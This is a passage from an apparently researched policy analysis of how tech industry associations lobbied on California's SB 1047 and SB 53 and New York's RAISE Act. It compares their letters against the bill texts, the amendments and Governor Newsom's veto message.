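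The July text still allowed fines of 10 or 30 percent of the cost of the training computation for a violation that hurt no one. The final text allowed them only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. This was the largest concession, but some enforcement remained possible even without harm. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop violating the law, and the August amendments removed the July requirement that the court first find harm or an imminent risk. Courts would instead have applied the ordinary rule, which, Calvin noted, requires a threat of irreparable injury. Operators of computing clusters could also owe up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, whether or not anyone was harmed.

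The amended bill still gave a developer's duties to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. This protected people who adapt open models, but the bill was less clear about who would be responsible for cheaper modifications. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning met the same cost threshold. Read literally, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed at little cost was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This was probably a drafting error, because the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, and a court could have found that the original model had made the harm possible. Still, the associations could have used the wording to argue that their members' legal exposure was narrower than it seemed, but their letters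 from late August and September never mention it.

Some of the other concessions removed provisions that the bill's supporters had valued. Legislators dropped the requirement to publish uniform prices, which Economic Security California Action had presented as a benefit for startups. They also reduced CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Chamber of Progress had praised in March, to a report on how the state might create one, and even the report depended on money in a future budget.

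The bill also became stricter in places. Annual independent audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, a change missing from Calvin's list. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 2027 to write the rules for those audits, so the first audits could have taken place before the rules existed. Developers would also have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, instead of only sending them to the state.

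The bill kept much of its core: the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the shutdown requirement, incident reporting, customer checks by cloud companies, and the attorney general's power to seek damages, including punitive damages. It also still voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its customers, so a company could not have used its terms of service to avoid that liability.

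### Why the coalition still opposed the bill

On August 23 the coalition sent Assembly members the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a short letter urging them to vote no. It acknowledged that the amendments had "touched on certain concerns" and named two, the penalty of perjury and the timing of training. It did not mention the removal of the Frontier Model Division or the new limit on fines, although the associations had objected to the division in March.

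The coalition's main remaining complaint was that SB 1047 would hold developers liable for any potential harm from a model built on theirs, even if they had no part in building it. For example, a third party might fine-tune a model on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had left out. The coalition compared this to requiring the designer of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with it, and holding the designer "automatically liable" for the resulting harm.

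The comparison does not fit the final text. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, so a developer that had done so would not have violated that duty even if a disaster followed. The August amendments also limited the bill to harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained that a developer would not be responsible if a criminal could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model did not help.

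But the coalition was right that a developer could be liable for a stranger's actions. If the original model did help, a court would have to decide whether the developer had taken enough care against a modification it had neither made nor seen. The amendments did not remove this uncertainty for companies that publish their models. The coalition asked whether a developer could ever reasonably proceed if it could not totally eliminate the possibility that someone would misuse its model to make a weapon. Under ordinary negligence law it often could, since the standard does not require eliminating risk, but a developer could not predict which precautions a jury would expect.

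The coalition's other examples were weaker. It complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, without mentioning that a campaign would count only if it caused mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or something comparably grave. It also objected that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". Both the July and final texts say "train" instead of "deploy", which matters because far more customers run large models than train them. The duty applied only when a customer used enough computation to train a covered model, and the final text let cloud companies ask for a corporate contact instead of a named person's details.

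These errors are minor compared with the coalition's more basic objection, that SB 1047 regulated "the technology itself" when the state should regulate what people do with it. No concession by Wiener on perjury, fines or the standard of care would have answered that objection, because it applied to any bill that placed duties on model developers. The coalition wrote that no amount of clarification could fix "what is broken at its core". It proposed no amendments, consistent with its outright opposition since March.

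The coalition may also have refused to settle because it thought Newsom might veto the bill, and a compromise would have made the bill easier to sign. In May, at an AI summit in Berkeley, he had warned against over-regulating AI and chasing "a shiny object", and the coalition later quoted this to him. Its letters don't show how its members weighed the chance of a veto.

The coalition took the voluntary safety commitments that many of its members had signed at the White House as a sign that the national approach was working. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted him defending SB 1047 as a "light touch" measure that put into law what the largest companies had already promised. This was true of the testing, but the bill's audits, customer checks and liability went further than the companies' promises.

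The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. Reported counts of the vote range from 41–16 in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* to 48–16 in Tech Policy Press's tracker and 49–15 in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. They probably differ because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call. The Senate approved the amended text 29–9 the next day. It had passed a stricter version 32–1 in May, so the bill lost support in the Senate while Wiener was making concessions.

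### Three requests for a veto

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom first, on August 22, before either house had voted on the final text. Its letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), is short and milder than the other two requests. The Chamber accepted that government had "an important and appropriate role" in regulating AI, but called SB 1047 premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. It was also concerned about small businesses that use open-source models to compete with larger rivals. It cited its own survey, which found that nearly a third of California's small businesses used AI to increase their profits, and a McKinsey estimate that generative AI would contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. These figures suggest that AI is valuable, but they don't show how much of that value SB 1047 would have put at risk.

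The Chamber never used the word "liability", and it opposed the bill only "as drafted". Its letter was about the supply of AI tools rather than the legal risks of making them, perhaps because the Chamber represents companies in every industry, most of which would never train a covered model.

The second request came on August 28 from eight groups, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). They were:

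- Chamber of Progress
- NetChoice, a trade association of online companies that often sues to block state internet laws
- the Bay Area Council, which represents employers around San Francisco
- the Silicon Valley Leadership Group
- Engine, which lobbies for startups
- the Context Fund, which opposed the bill on behalf of open-source AI
- the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, two free-market policy organizations

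They described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". In the letter, which NetChoice (2024) posted, they accepted that the bill's supporters had made amendments in good faith, but wrote that these could not fix the bill's fundamental problem, which was that it regulated "model development instead of misuse". The CalChamber coalition had the same basic objection.

The eight groups' most distinctive claim was that the harms were "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law meant to prevent the first such event has to be in place before it happens. They also cited academic research concluding that language models cannot learn independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding has little bearing on a chemical or biological attack by a person using a model for help. They wrote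 that many technologists opposed the bill, citing a page on the website of the Context Fund, which was one of the eight signatories.

The groups made a more specific objection to how the bill measured cost. It set its thresholds by the "average market prices" of cloud computing, and the groups argued that no one could work out the average because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. The objection has some merit, since the 10 and 30 percent fines also depended on the average. But whether the bill covered a model depended on the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost, which left less room for the "regulatory whim" that the groups feared.

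They made a political comparison with Europe, noting that Gerard de Graaf, a European Union official, had described SB 1047 as essential to aligning California's policy with Europe's, and warning against copying a region that had failed to build a strong technology industry. They did not ask California to wait for federal standards, an argument Chamber of Progress had also left out in March.

CalChamber and 13 other organizations sent the third and longest request on September 6. Ronak Daylami, who had written the March letter, signed it. The other signatories included CCIA, TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had also signed the August 28 letter, and NVCA, which had lobbied the Assembly separately in August. Several were new to the coalition: the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers of commerce, Tech San Diego, the state branch of the National Association of Women Business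 Owners and the Technology Councils of North America (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). SIIA and the California Manufacturers and Technology Association had joined the March letter but did not sign this one, though that doesn't show that they had changed their minds.

Most of the September letter repeats the floor letter, including the engine comparison and the misquoted rule on computing clusters. The letter also told Newsom that existing law punished people who misuse AI, and that SB 1047 would regulate a technology "that does not yet exist" to guard against threats that did not appear imminent. The coalition described the bill's opponents as the widest range of stakeholders ever to unite against a single AI bill.

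The coalition had warned since May of "tens of millions of dollars" in costs to the state, a sum that at first included the cost of CalCompute. By September it was using the same phrase for lost tax revenue, and it gave no calculation for either claim. Tens of millions would be a small loss for a state that spends around $300 billion a year, so the figure does not support the coalition's warning of potentially devastating effects on the AI industry.

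### Democrats in Congress

All three requests relied on California Democrats in Congress, whose criticism was politically more useful to the associations than anything they could say themselves.

The U.S. Chamber cited Zoe Lofgren's letter to Wiener, which objected to relying on unwritten federal guidance, and an August 13 statement by Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. The Chamber said both had raised concerns about the bill's "vast scope". The eight groups quoted an August 15 letter to Newsom from eight members of the state's congressional delegation. The members thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users did with their products, and "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". They wrote on the day the committee approved the amendments, so they were probably responding to the earlier text, which required certification under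 penalty of perjury. Two weeks later, the eight groups used the quotation against the new reasonable care standard, which did not require complete control.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco, was the most prominent critic. In the floor letter, the coalition quoted her statement that many members of Congress considered SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". In the September letter, it ended its argument for a veto by quoting that judgment without mentioning her colleagues.

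Pelosi, Lofgren and Khanna had some interest in the outcome, since they all represented the area where many AI companies and their employees were based. Lofgren's detailed criticisms deserve more weight than Pelosi's one-line verdict, because readers could check them against the bill.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he named none of the associations but answered several of their arguments. The table compares the three requests with his reasons.

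| Argument | U.S. Chamber, August 22 | Eight groups, August 28 | CalChamber and 13 others, September 6 | Newsom, September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill would hurt innovation or the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raised briefly |
| Size and cost are the wrong test of danger | No | Only that cost is hard to measure | Yes | Accepted |
| The state should regulate how people use AI, not its development | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted in part |
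| The threats are theoretical or remote | No | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| The federal government should lead | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected as a reason for California to do nothing |
| Developers should not answer for other people's misuse | No | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Open-source models would suffer | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned |

Newsom's main reason for the veto was one the CalChamber coalition had listed last. The coalition had written that defining covered models by computing power and cost made the bill both too broad and too narrow, because cheaper models could also cause critical harm. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He added that the bill did not account for whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting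 or made critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

The final text partly supports his complaint. The Government Operations Agency could have updated the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum, so cheaper models would have stayed outside the law however dangerous they were.

Newsom's two objections support different changes to the law, as the associations' had in the spring. The danger of small models is a reason to cover more developers, while a focus on high-risk settings would move the duties to hospitals, banks and other users. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, rejected regulating use instead of development. He argued that once a company has built a system unsafely, the state cannot enforce limits on how people use it, so the rules have to apply to development. His argument is strong for models that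 anyone can download, but weaker for models that customers reach through the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off.

Newsom rejected the claim that "there's no problem here to solve". He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors" must be enforceable. Chamber of Progress had come closest to claiming there was no problem. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, its release after the Assembly vote, policy director Todd O'Boyle said legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

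Newsom also disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence and science. He cited the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that was writing guidance on national security risks, as a source of evidence for California to use, whereas the associations had cited it as a reason for California to hold back.

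Newsom gave the associations the veto they wanted, but his message accepted only some of their reasons. He wrote nothing about liability for third parties' actions, open-source models, customer checks or the shutdown requirement, which took up much of the CalChamber coalition's letter. He may have agreed with the coalition on those points, but the message does not commit him to any of them. The overlap on model size does not show that the coalition persuaded him, because he had voiced his worry about over-regulation in May and had heard similar objections from many other people by September.

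### The offer of a bill the next year

In its September 6 letter, the coalition praised the White House's executive order and voluntary commitments and wrote that it "would even support doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year. It suggested building on the safety standards that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had just released.

This was the first time a coalition letter on SB 1047 had described a state AI safety measure the coalition might support. The offer was cautious, since "something similar" could mean voluntary commitments, and the federal standards were also voluntary. In its floor letter two weeks earlier, the coalition had called those standards "draft guidance". A bill based on them might have required developers to follow the guidance, or only to state whether they did.

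CalChamber repeated the offer in January 2025 in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), a review of the previous year's bills. It was open to "reasonable safety frameworks that do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves", and to voluntary commitments through an executive order or a bill. It also accepted laws that required certain best practices or prohibited certain uses of AI. CalChamber promised to take part in the work of the expert group that Newsom had appointed on the day of the veto. It still objected to SB 1047, complaining that legislators had constantly changed the bill without addressing CalChamber's major concerns.

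## SB 53 in 2025: from a whistleblower bill to a disclosure law that some groups opposed only in part

SB 53 began with two parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed, protection for employees who report dangers and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Wiener added disclosure duties in July 2025, after Newsom's appointed expert group published its report, and legislators narrowed them on September 5. The associations said nothing about the bill in spring, but by September some opposed all of it and others asked for changes.

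### The spring version

The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) considered on April 8 covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on the computation for a model. It barred them from punishing an employee for warning the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague that the developer's work posed a "critical risk". The bill defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers also had to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

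CalChamber's coalition had complained about the same monthly updates in SB 1047, but the committee's staff recorded no opposition to SB 53. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the committee recommended the bill for the consent calendar, a list of undisputed measures, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28.

The associations' silence probably didn't mean they agreed with the bill, because by September three of them were arguing that California should not have a special whistleblower rule for AI companies. They may have seen little reason to fight a small bill before the governor's experts had reported.

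### What the governor's experts recommended

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. CalChamber had publicized Li's criticism of SB 1047 the year before, so the associations could not easily dismiss the report as the work of that bill's supporters.

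Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report at length in their analysis for a hearing on July 16. The experts started from the premise that developers know more about their models' risks than anyone else. They compared this with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. They recommended that developers disclose the risks they find and what they do about them, that developers report serious incidents, and that users have a voluntary way to report them too. They suggested that whistleblower protection could cover dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no law.

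They considered disclosure alone insufficient because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and they called risk assessment by independent third parties "essential". They also argued that companies could benefit from regulation, since disclosure and outside verification could leave them with less legal exposure than waiting for lawsuits after an accident.

The experts were more cautious about which developers to cover. They wrote that a compute threshold, if the state used one at all, might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They advised against general thresholds based on company size, which could miss small firms with powerful models and catch large firms only experimenting with AI. They also wanted the state to be able to update its thresholds and to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI models add beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines.

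### The July amendments

Wiener announced the new text on July 9, and Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, presented it as a "trust-but-verify" approach that drew on the experts' recommendations. The bill now applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how they tested for and reduced catastrophic risks. They would also have to publish a transparency report with each new model and their assessments of risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

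The bill required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk, but it set no safety standard and did not forbid the release of a dangerous model. From 2027, the attorney general could redefine which developers the law covered. The text left the penalty amount blank.

At the July 16 hearing the committee made the bill stricter. It added annual independent audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own protocols. Staff acknowledged that the auditing industry was immature, but argued that a requirement four years away would help it grow. They also argued that developers shouldn't assess their own compliance, just as students don't grade their own exams. The committee lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and required developers to report incidents that threatened lives to the authorities within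 24 hours. Developers also had to disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled, the only part of SB 1047's shutdown requirement that remained.

One amendment narrowed the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently proposed. Staff justified the change by quoting the experts' doubts about compute thresholds, but did not mention that the same experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The bill also had a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would not cover large companies that only dabbled in AI. This addressed the experts' worry about covering such companies, but not their worry about small firms with powerful models.

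### Two readings of one report

Wiener said he had written SB 53 to align with the experts' findings, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, joined allied groups in a letter to legislators that matched parts of the bill to four recommendations in the experts' report: published protocols, reports before release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The groups conceded that the report did not endorse any particular bill. They quoted its advice to keep thresholds up to date, but not its doubts about using compute thresholds at all.

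In an "oppose unless amended" letter on July 12, CalChamber's coalition listed places where the bill diverged from the report. The letter quoted the report's passage on compute as a first filter and its warning that companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully.

Committee staff and the coalition quoted the same sentence on marginal risk. Staff used it to defend the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, arguing that a search engine can point to articles about pathogens, but a frontier model can combine them and guide a user through making a pathogen. The coalition replied that the definition also covered things ordinary software could already do, such as helping with a cyberattack. The coalition was right about the cyberattack clause, and in September legislators limited it to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

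In the long passages that staff reproduced, the coalition did not mention that the experts had called third-party assessment essential. But by debating how well the bill matched the report, the associations had largely stopped arguing that California should do nothing. They also wrote that they expected amendments could resolve their concerns, something they had never written about SB 1047.

### What changed on September 5

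The September 5 amendments were the bill's last. The table shows the five most noticeable changes, and whether the coalition had asked for them in its July letter or the other associations had in their letters that summer.

| What legislators did | Had an association asked for it? |
|---|---|
| Dropped the audits due to start in 2030 | Yes. The Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance objected to them in August. The coalition wrote in July, before the committee added them. |
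| Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million | No. The coalition opposed using developer size at all. |
| Cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | Not directly. The coalition wrote when the amount was still blank, and asked for time to correct violations and for enforcement against material failures only. |
| Removed contractors from whistleblower protection | Yes. The coalition objected to counting contractors as employees. |
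| Barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models | No, although two associations complained about separate state laws. |

The associations got more than they had proposed on contractors. In July they suggested that the bill could protect both employees and contractors by defining a "covered person" instead of broadening the definition of "employee". Legislators removed contractors altogether, so the bill no longer protected outside testers and auditors.

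In September legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but they also raised the maximum for minor violations. The July amendments had set three levels. An unknowing violation that endangered no one carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender would have 30 days to correct it without penalty. The next level went up to $100,000. Only a knowing violation that created a serious danger could bring a penalty of $1 million, or $10 million if repeated. The September version replaced these levels with a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on the severity of the violation, and removed the 30-day period, a protection the associations had wanted. The maximum for a company that forgot to post a document therefore rose a hundredfold, though a court would be unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document because it has to consider severity.

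The July letter seems to have had more influence on the bill's definitions. The associations had called "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" confusingly similar, and legislators merged them. They had complained that the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and legislators kept only the single incident. Legislators also adopted three of the six exclusions the associations had suggested: information that was already public, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Extortion, theft by deception and cyberattacks stayed in the definition.

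Legislators made three other changes that followed requests in the letter. They removed the requirement to describe safeguards "in specific detail", let developers put the transparency report inside the model cards they already publish, and dropped the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered. The California Department of Technology will instead make annual recommendations, which only the legislature can adopt. The associations had asked for adaptable rules but opposed giving the attorney general "unfettered" authority. The 10^26 threshold can therefore go out of date unless legislators act, a risk the associations had warned about in July.

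Some of the narrowing reduced what the state will learn. The July text required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The Business Software Alliance objected that this would cover an employee who gained access through a clerical error and changed nothing. The final text covers unauthorized access or theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. This excludes the clerical error, but it also means a foreign government could steal a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident if nobody was hurt.

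### What the final text requires

The law has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer, regardless of size, must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, protect whistleblowers, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

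Large frontier developers must also publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how they set and test thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Their release reports must summarize their risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

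In the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, staff describe the civil penalty as applying only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but there is no obvious penalty for ignoring them, apart from the whistleblower rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's incident reporting if they are at least as strict, which partly addresses the earlier complaint about overlapping standards. The law keeps CalCompute as a plan that depends on future funding.

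### What the joint letter still asked for

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet responded to this text within days and kept their position of "oppose unless amended". Their remaining requests concerned five parts of the bill.

They wanted the bill to cover models according to risk, whatever the size of the developer. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the experts had used as an example of a small firm with an influential model, and quoted in full the experts' caution about developer-level thresholds. This was a fair use of the report. But they described the bill as covering frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, omitting the lighter duties on smaller frontier developers. Even without the revenue test, the bill's compute threshold would have excluded a company like DeepSeek unless its models had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

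The exemption they wanted for models that others had modified addressed a real ambiguity in the bill. Developers must report incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models, but it is unclear whether those include modified copies of open models. Their July complaint that such reporting was infeasible was overstated, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident and the bill doesn't require it to monitor every copy. An exemption would also have let a developer stay silent after learning that someone had stripped the safeguards from its model and used it to kill people.

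On trade secrets, they objected to the confidential summaries of internal risks. They called quarterly reporting unnecessary, without mentioning that a developer could propose another schedule, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from the state. They claimed that the experts had warned "against this level of disclosure", but the passage they quoted was about publishing specific vulnerabilities. The September text had moved these assessments from public websites to a state office that must restrict access to them, although a breach at that office is a real danger.

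They also objected to requiring companies to justify any redactions in their published documents. Developers could already withhold trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity or national security, so the dispute was over whether they had to describe what they had removed.

The associations argued that the whistleblower section duplicated existing law. California's general rule protects employees who report violations of law, but as the bill's sponsors pointed out, much dangerous conduct in AI development may not be illegal. The associations cited a state rule on unsafe working conditions, which would not obviously cover a danger to the public. They also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law mainly about corporate fraud, and wrote that it protected reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". A few lines later, they called SB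 53's standard, a "specific and substantial danger", inherently subjective.

Finally, the associations repeated their July request for a 60-day right to cure. They had a reasonable case for some grace period, since legislators had just removed a shorter one. Sixty days would make sense for a missing document but less sense for an incident report due within 24 hours because lives are at risk, and the letter did not distinguish between the two. The associations also complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the required report is short and the final text lets a developer amend it later.

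### How consistent the coalition was with 2024

The three associations wrote that their objection to using developer size as a criterion was "consistent with our position in SB 1047". They had indeed called size a poor measure of danger throughout 2024.

In 2024 the coalition opposed any regulation of the technology itself, and CalChamber still did in January 2025. By September, however, CalChamber and its partners were asking California to impose duties on more model developers, through "a risk-based framework for all frontier models".

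Their members' interests may explain part of this. The law's strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue, so they fall mainly on the largest companies, several of which belong to TechNet or CCIA, and not on their smaller rivals. In the July letter, under a heading about competing viewpoints in industry, the coalition warned legislators to avoid "granting competitive advantages". Or the associations may have known that legislators would not extend the law to smaller firms, and found the objection useful because it came from the governor's own experts.

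The coalition dropped other arguments because they did not apply to SB 53. CalChamber (2024) had criticized SB 1047 in its veto request for "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability", customer checks and kill switches, none of which SB 53 contained. In its July 2025 letter, the coalition acknowledged the difference and thanked Wiener for the new focus.

The argument that California should wait for the federal government, which CalChamber (2024) put first in its March 2024 letter, also seems to have faded. It does not appear in the passages staff quoted from the 2025 letters, although staff left out the opening of the September letter.

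The coalition was also smaller. Of the eight groups that signed the March 2024 letter, only CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association registered a position on SB 53. The other four do not appear in the committee's lists for July or September.

### The groups that opposed the whole bill

Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were the only outright opponents on the July list. Both had signed the veto request that Chamber of Progress announced in August 2024.

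Chamber of Progress asked legislators in a letter to oppose SB 53 "based on its recent amendments". It argued that detailed transparency reports would help competitors and attackers, and that even a justification for a redaction could reveal sensitive information. It also wrote that companies would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario", many of them speculative. It had similarly dismissed the dangers SB 1047 addressed as science fiction.

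Parts of the letter were out of date when staff quoted it in July. Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million compute cost threshold from the spring version that was no longer in the text. It also warned about the burden on startups, although the bill applied to a startup only if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its better argument was that evading human control was an abstract category of risk, hard to test for without agreed technical criteria, but the final text kept that category.

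The 2025 letter, as staff reproduced it, doesn't mention CalCompute, which O'Boyle (2024) had praised on the group's behalf. SB 53 revived CalCompute without SB 1047's liability rules, customer checks or ban on release.

In an August 12 letter, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Newsom to veto five AI bills, including SB 53, if they reached him in their current form. It credited Wiener with "meaningful engagement with industry" but wrote that SB 53 "still does not get it right". It argued that regulation this broad should be a federal matter and that a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of useful models.

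The association's main specific complaint was about the new audits. It took them as a sign that the bill had "moved in the wrong direction", back toward SB 1047, and predicted that they would drive innovation out of California. Like Chamber of Progress, it still objected to measuring computing capability by cost. It also told Newsom that signing any of the five bills would probably lower California's place in its own ranking of states friendly to innovation.

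The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent a more careful letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 21. The alliance accepted that governments had a "vital role" in setting guardrails for AI, but preferred a single national law. It argued that SB 53 treated a model used in critical infrastructure the same as one used for writing recipes, and that regulation should target high-risk uses instead. This objection was close to the CalChamber coalition's position in 2024, and no change to the bill's penalties or definitions could have resolved it.

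The alliance made the fullest case against audits. It argued that there were few established ways to choose a competent auditor, that auditors had no agreed standards to apply, and that they would need access to confidential information. These problems were real, though the 2030 start date left time to solve some of them. The alliance also wrote that the bill gave no protection to trade secrets in the audit summaries sent to the attorney general. This claim was overstated, because the amendments that created the audits also exempted the summaries from public records requests and barred the attorney general from including trade secrets in the annual public report.

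The September amendments removed the audits and narrowed the definitions that both associations had criticized. Both were still on the opposition list on September 11, but that list may not have been updated after the amendments, so it is weak evidence of their views on the new text.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) prepared another list for the final vote, and the two differ. It lists CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet together as opponents, without noting that they had asked for amendments. It leaves out Chamber of Progress but quotes the group's July letter as the argument against the bill, including the complaint about the $100 million threshold. On its own, the Senate's document makes the associations look more united than they were.

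The Silicon Valley Leadership Group appears as an opponent on every list after July, but staff did not quote its reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is on none of these lists, and no public letter from it on SB 53 has surfaced. It may have been neutral or left the bill to the California groups.

The Assembly passed the September 5 text on September 12 by 45 votes to 7, without any of the changes requested in the joint letter. The letter had left very little time for changes, because California's constitution requires a bill's final wording to be in print for 72 hours before a vote. On September 24 Encode AI (2025) and other supporters urged Newsom to sign the bill, again describing it as based on his working group's recommendations, and he signed it before the end of the month. The Consumer Technology Association had asked for a veto of the August version, objecting mainly to audits that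 were no longer in the bill.

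## The RAISE Act in Albany, spring to autumn 2025: a disclosure bill opposed as a liability bill

In spring 2025 the associations did not object to SB 53 in Sacramento, but several were opposing a much broader bill in Albany. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the same text in the Senate on March 27. Legislators published amended versions on June 3 and June 9, and both houses passed the second on June 12, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). The associations mainly argued that the bill would hold developers liable for what other people did with their models. The introduced text only partly supported this argument, and the June amendments weakened it further.

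### What Bores and Gounardes introduced

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Bores introduced it, applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a smaller model trained to match such a model's abilities through knowledge distillation.

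The bill applied regardless of a company's revenue, so it would reach companies that train very large models without selling anything, as the AI news site Transformer pointed out in October in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Transformer's example was Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Most of SB 53's duties would not apply to such a company.

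Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and send the attorney general a copy. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It could not deploy the model if doing so would still create an unreasonable risk. Deployment included internal use, except to develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law.

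The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with limited human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general if it showed that the risk of critical harm had increased.

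The bill also required an annual independent audit, starting when the act took effect, 90 days after it became law. SB 53's audit requirement, which was eventually removed, would have started more than four years later. The RAISE Act would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for warning of a serious risk, and barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability under the act on to customers.

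### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of June 9, was shorter and in most respects milder.

| Subject | As introduced in March | As passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, with up to $10,000 per violation for the employee | None |
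| Contracts that shift liability under the act | Void | Not mentioned |
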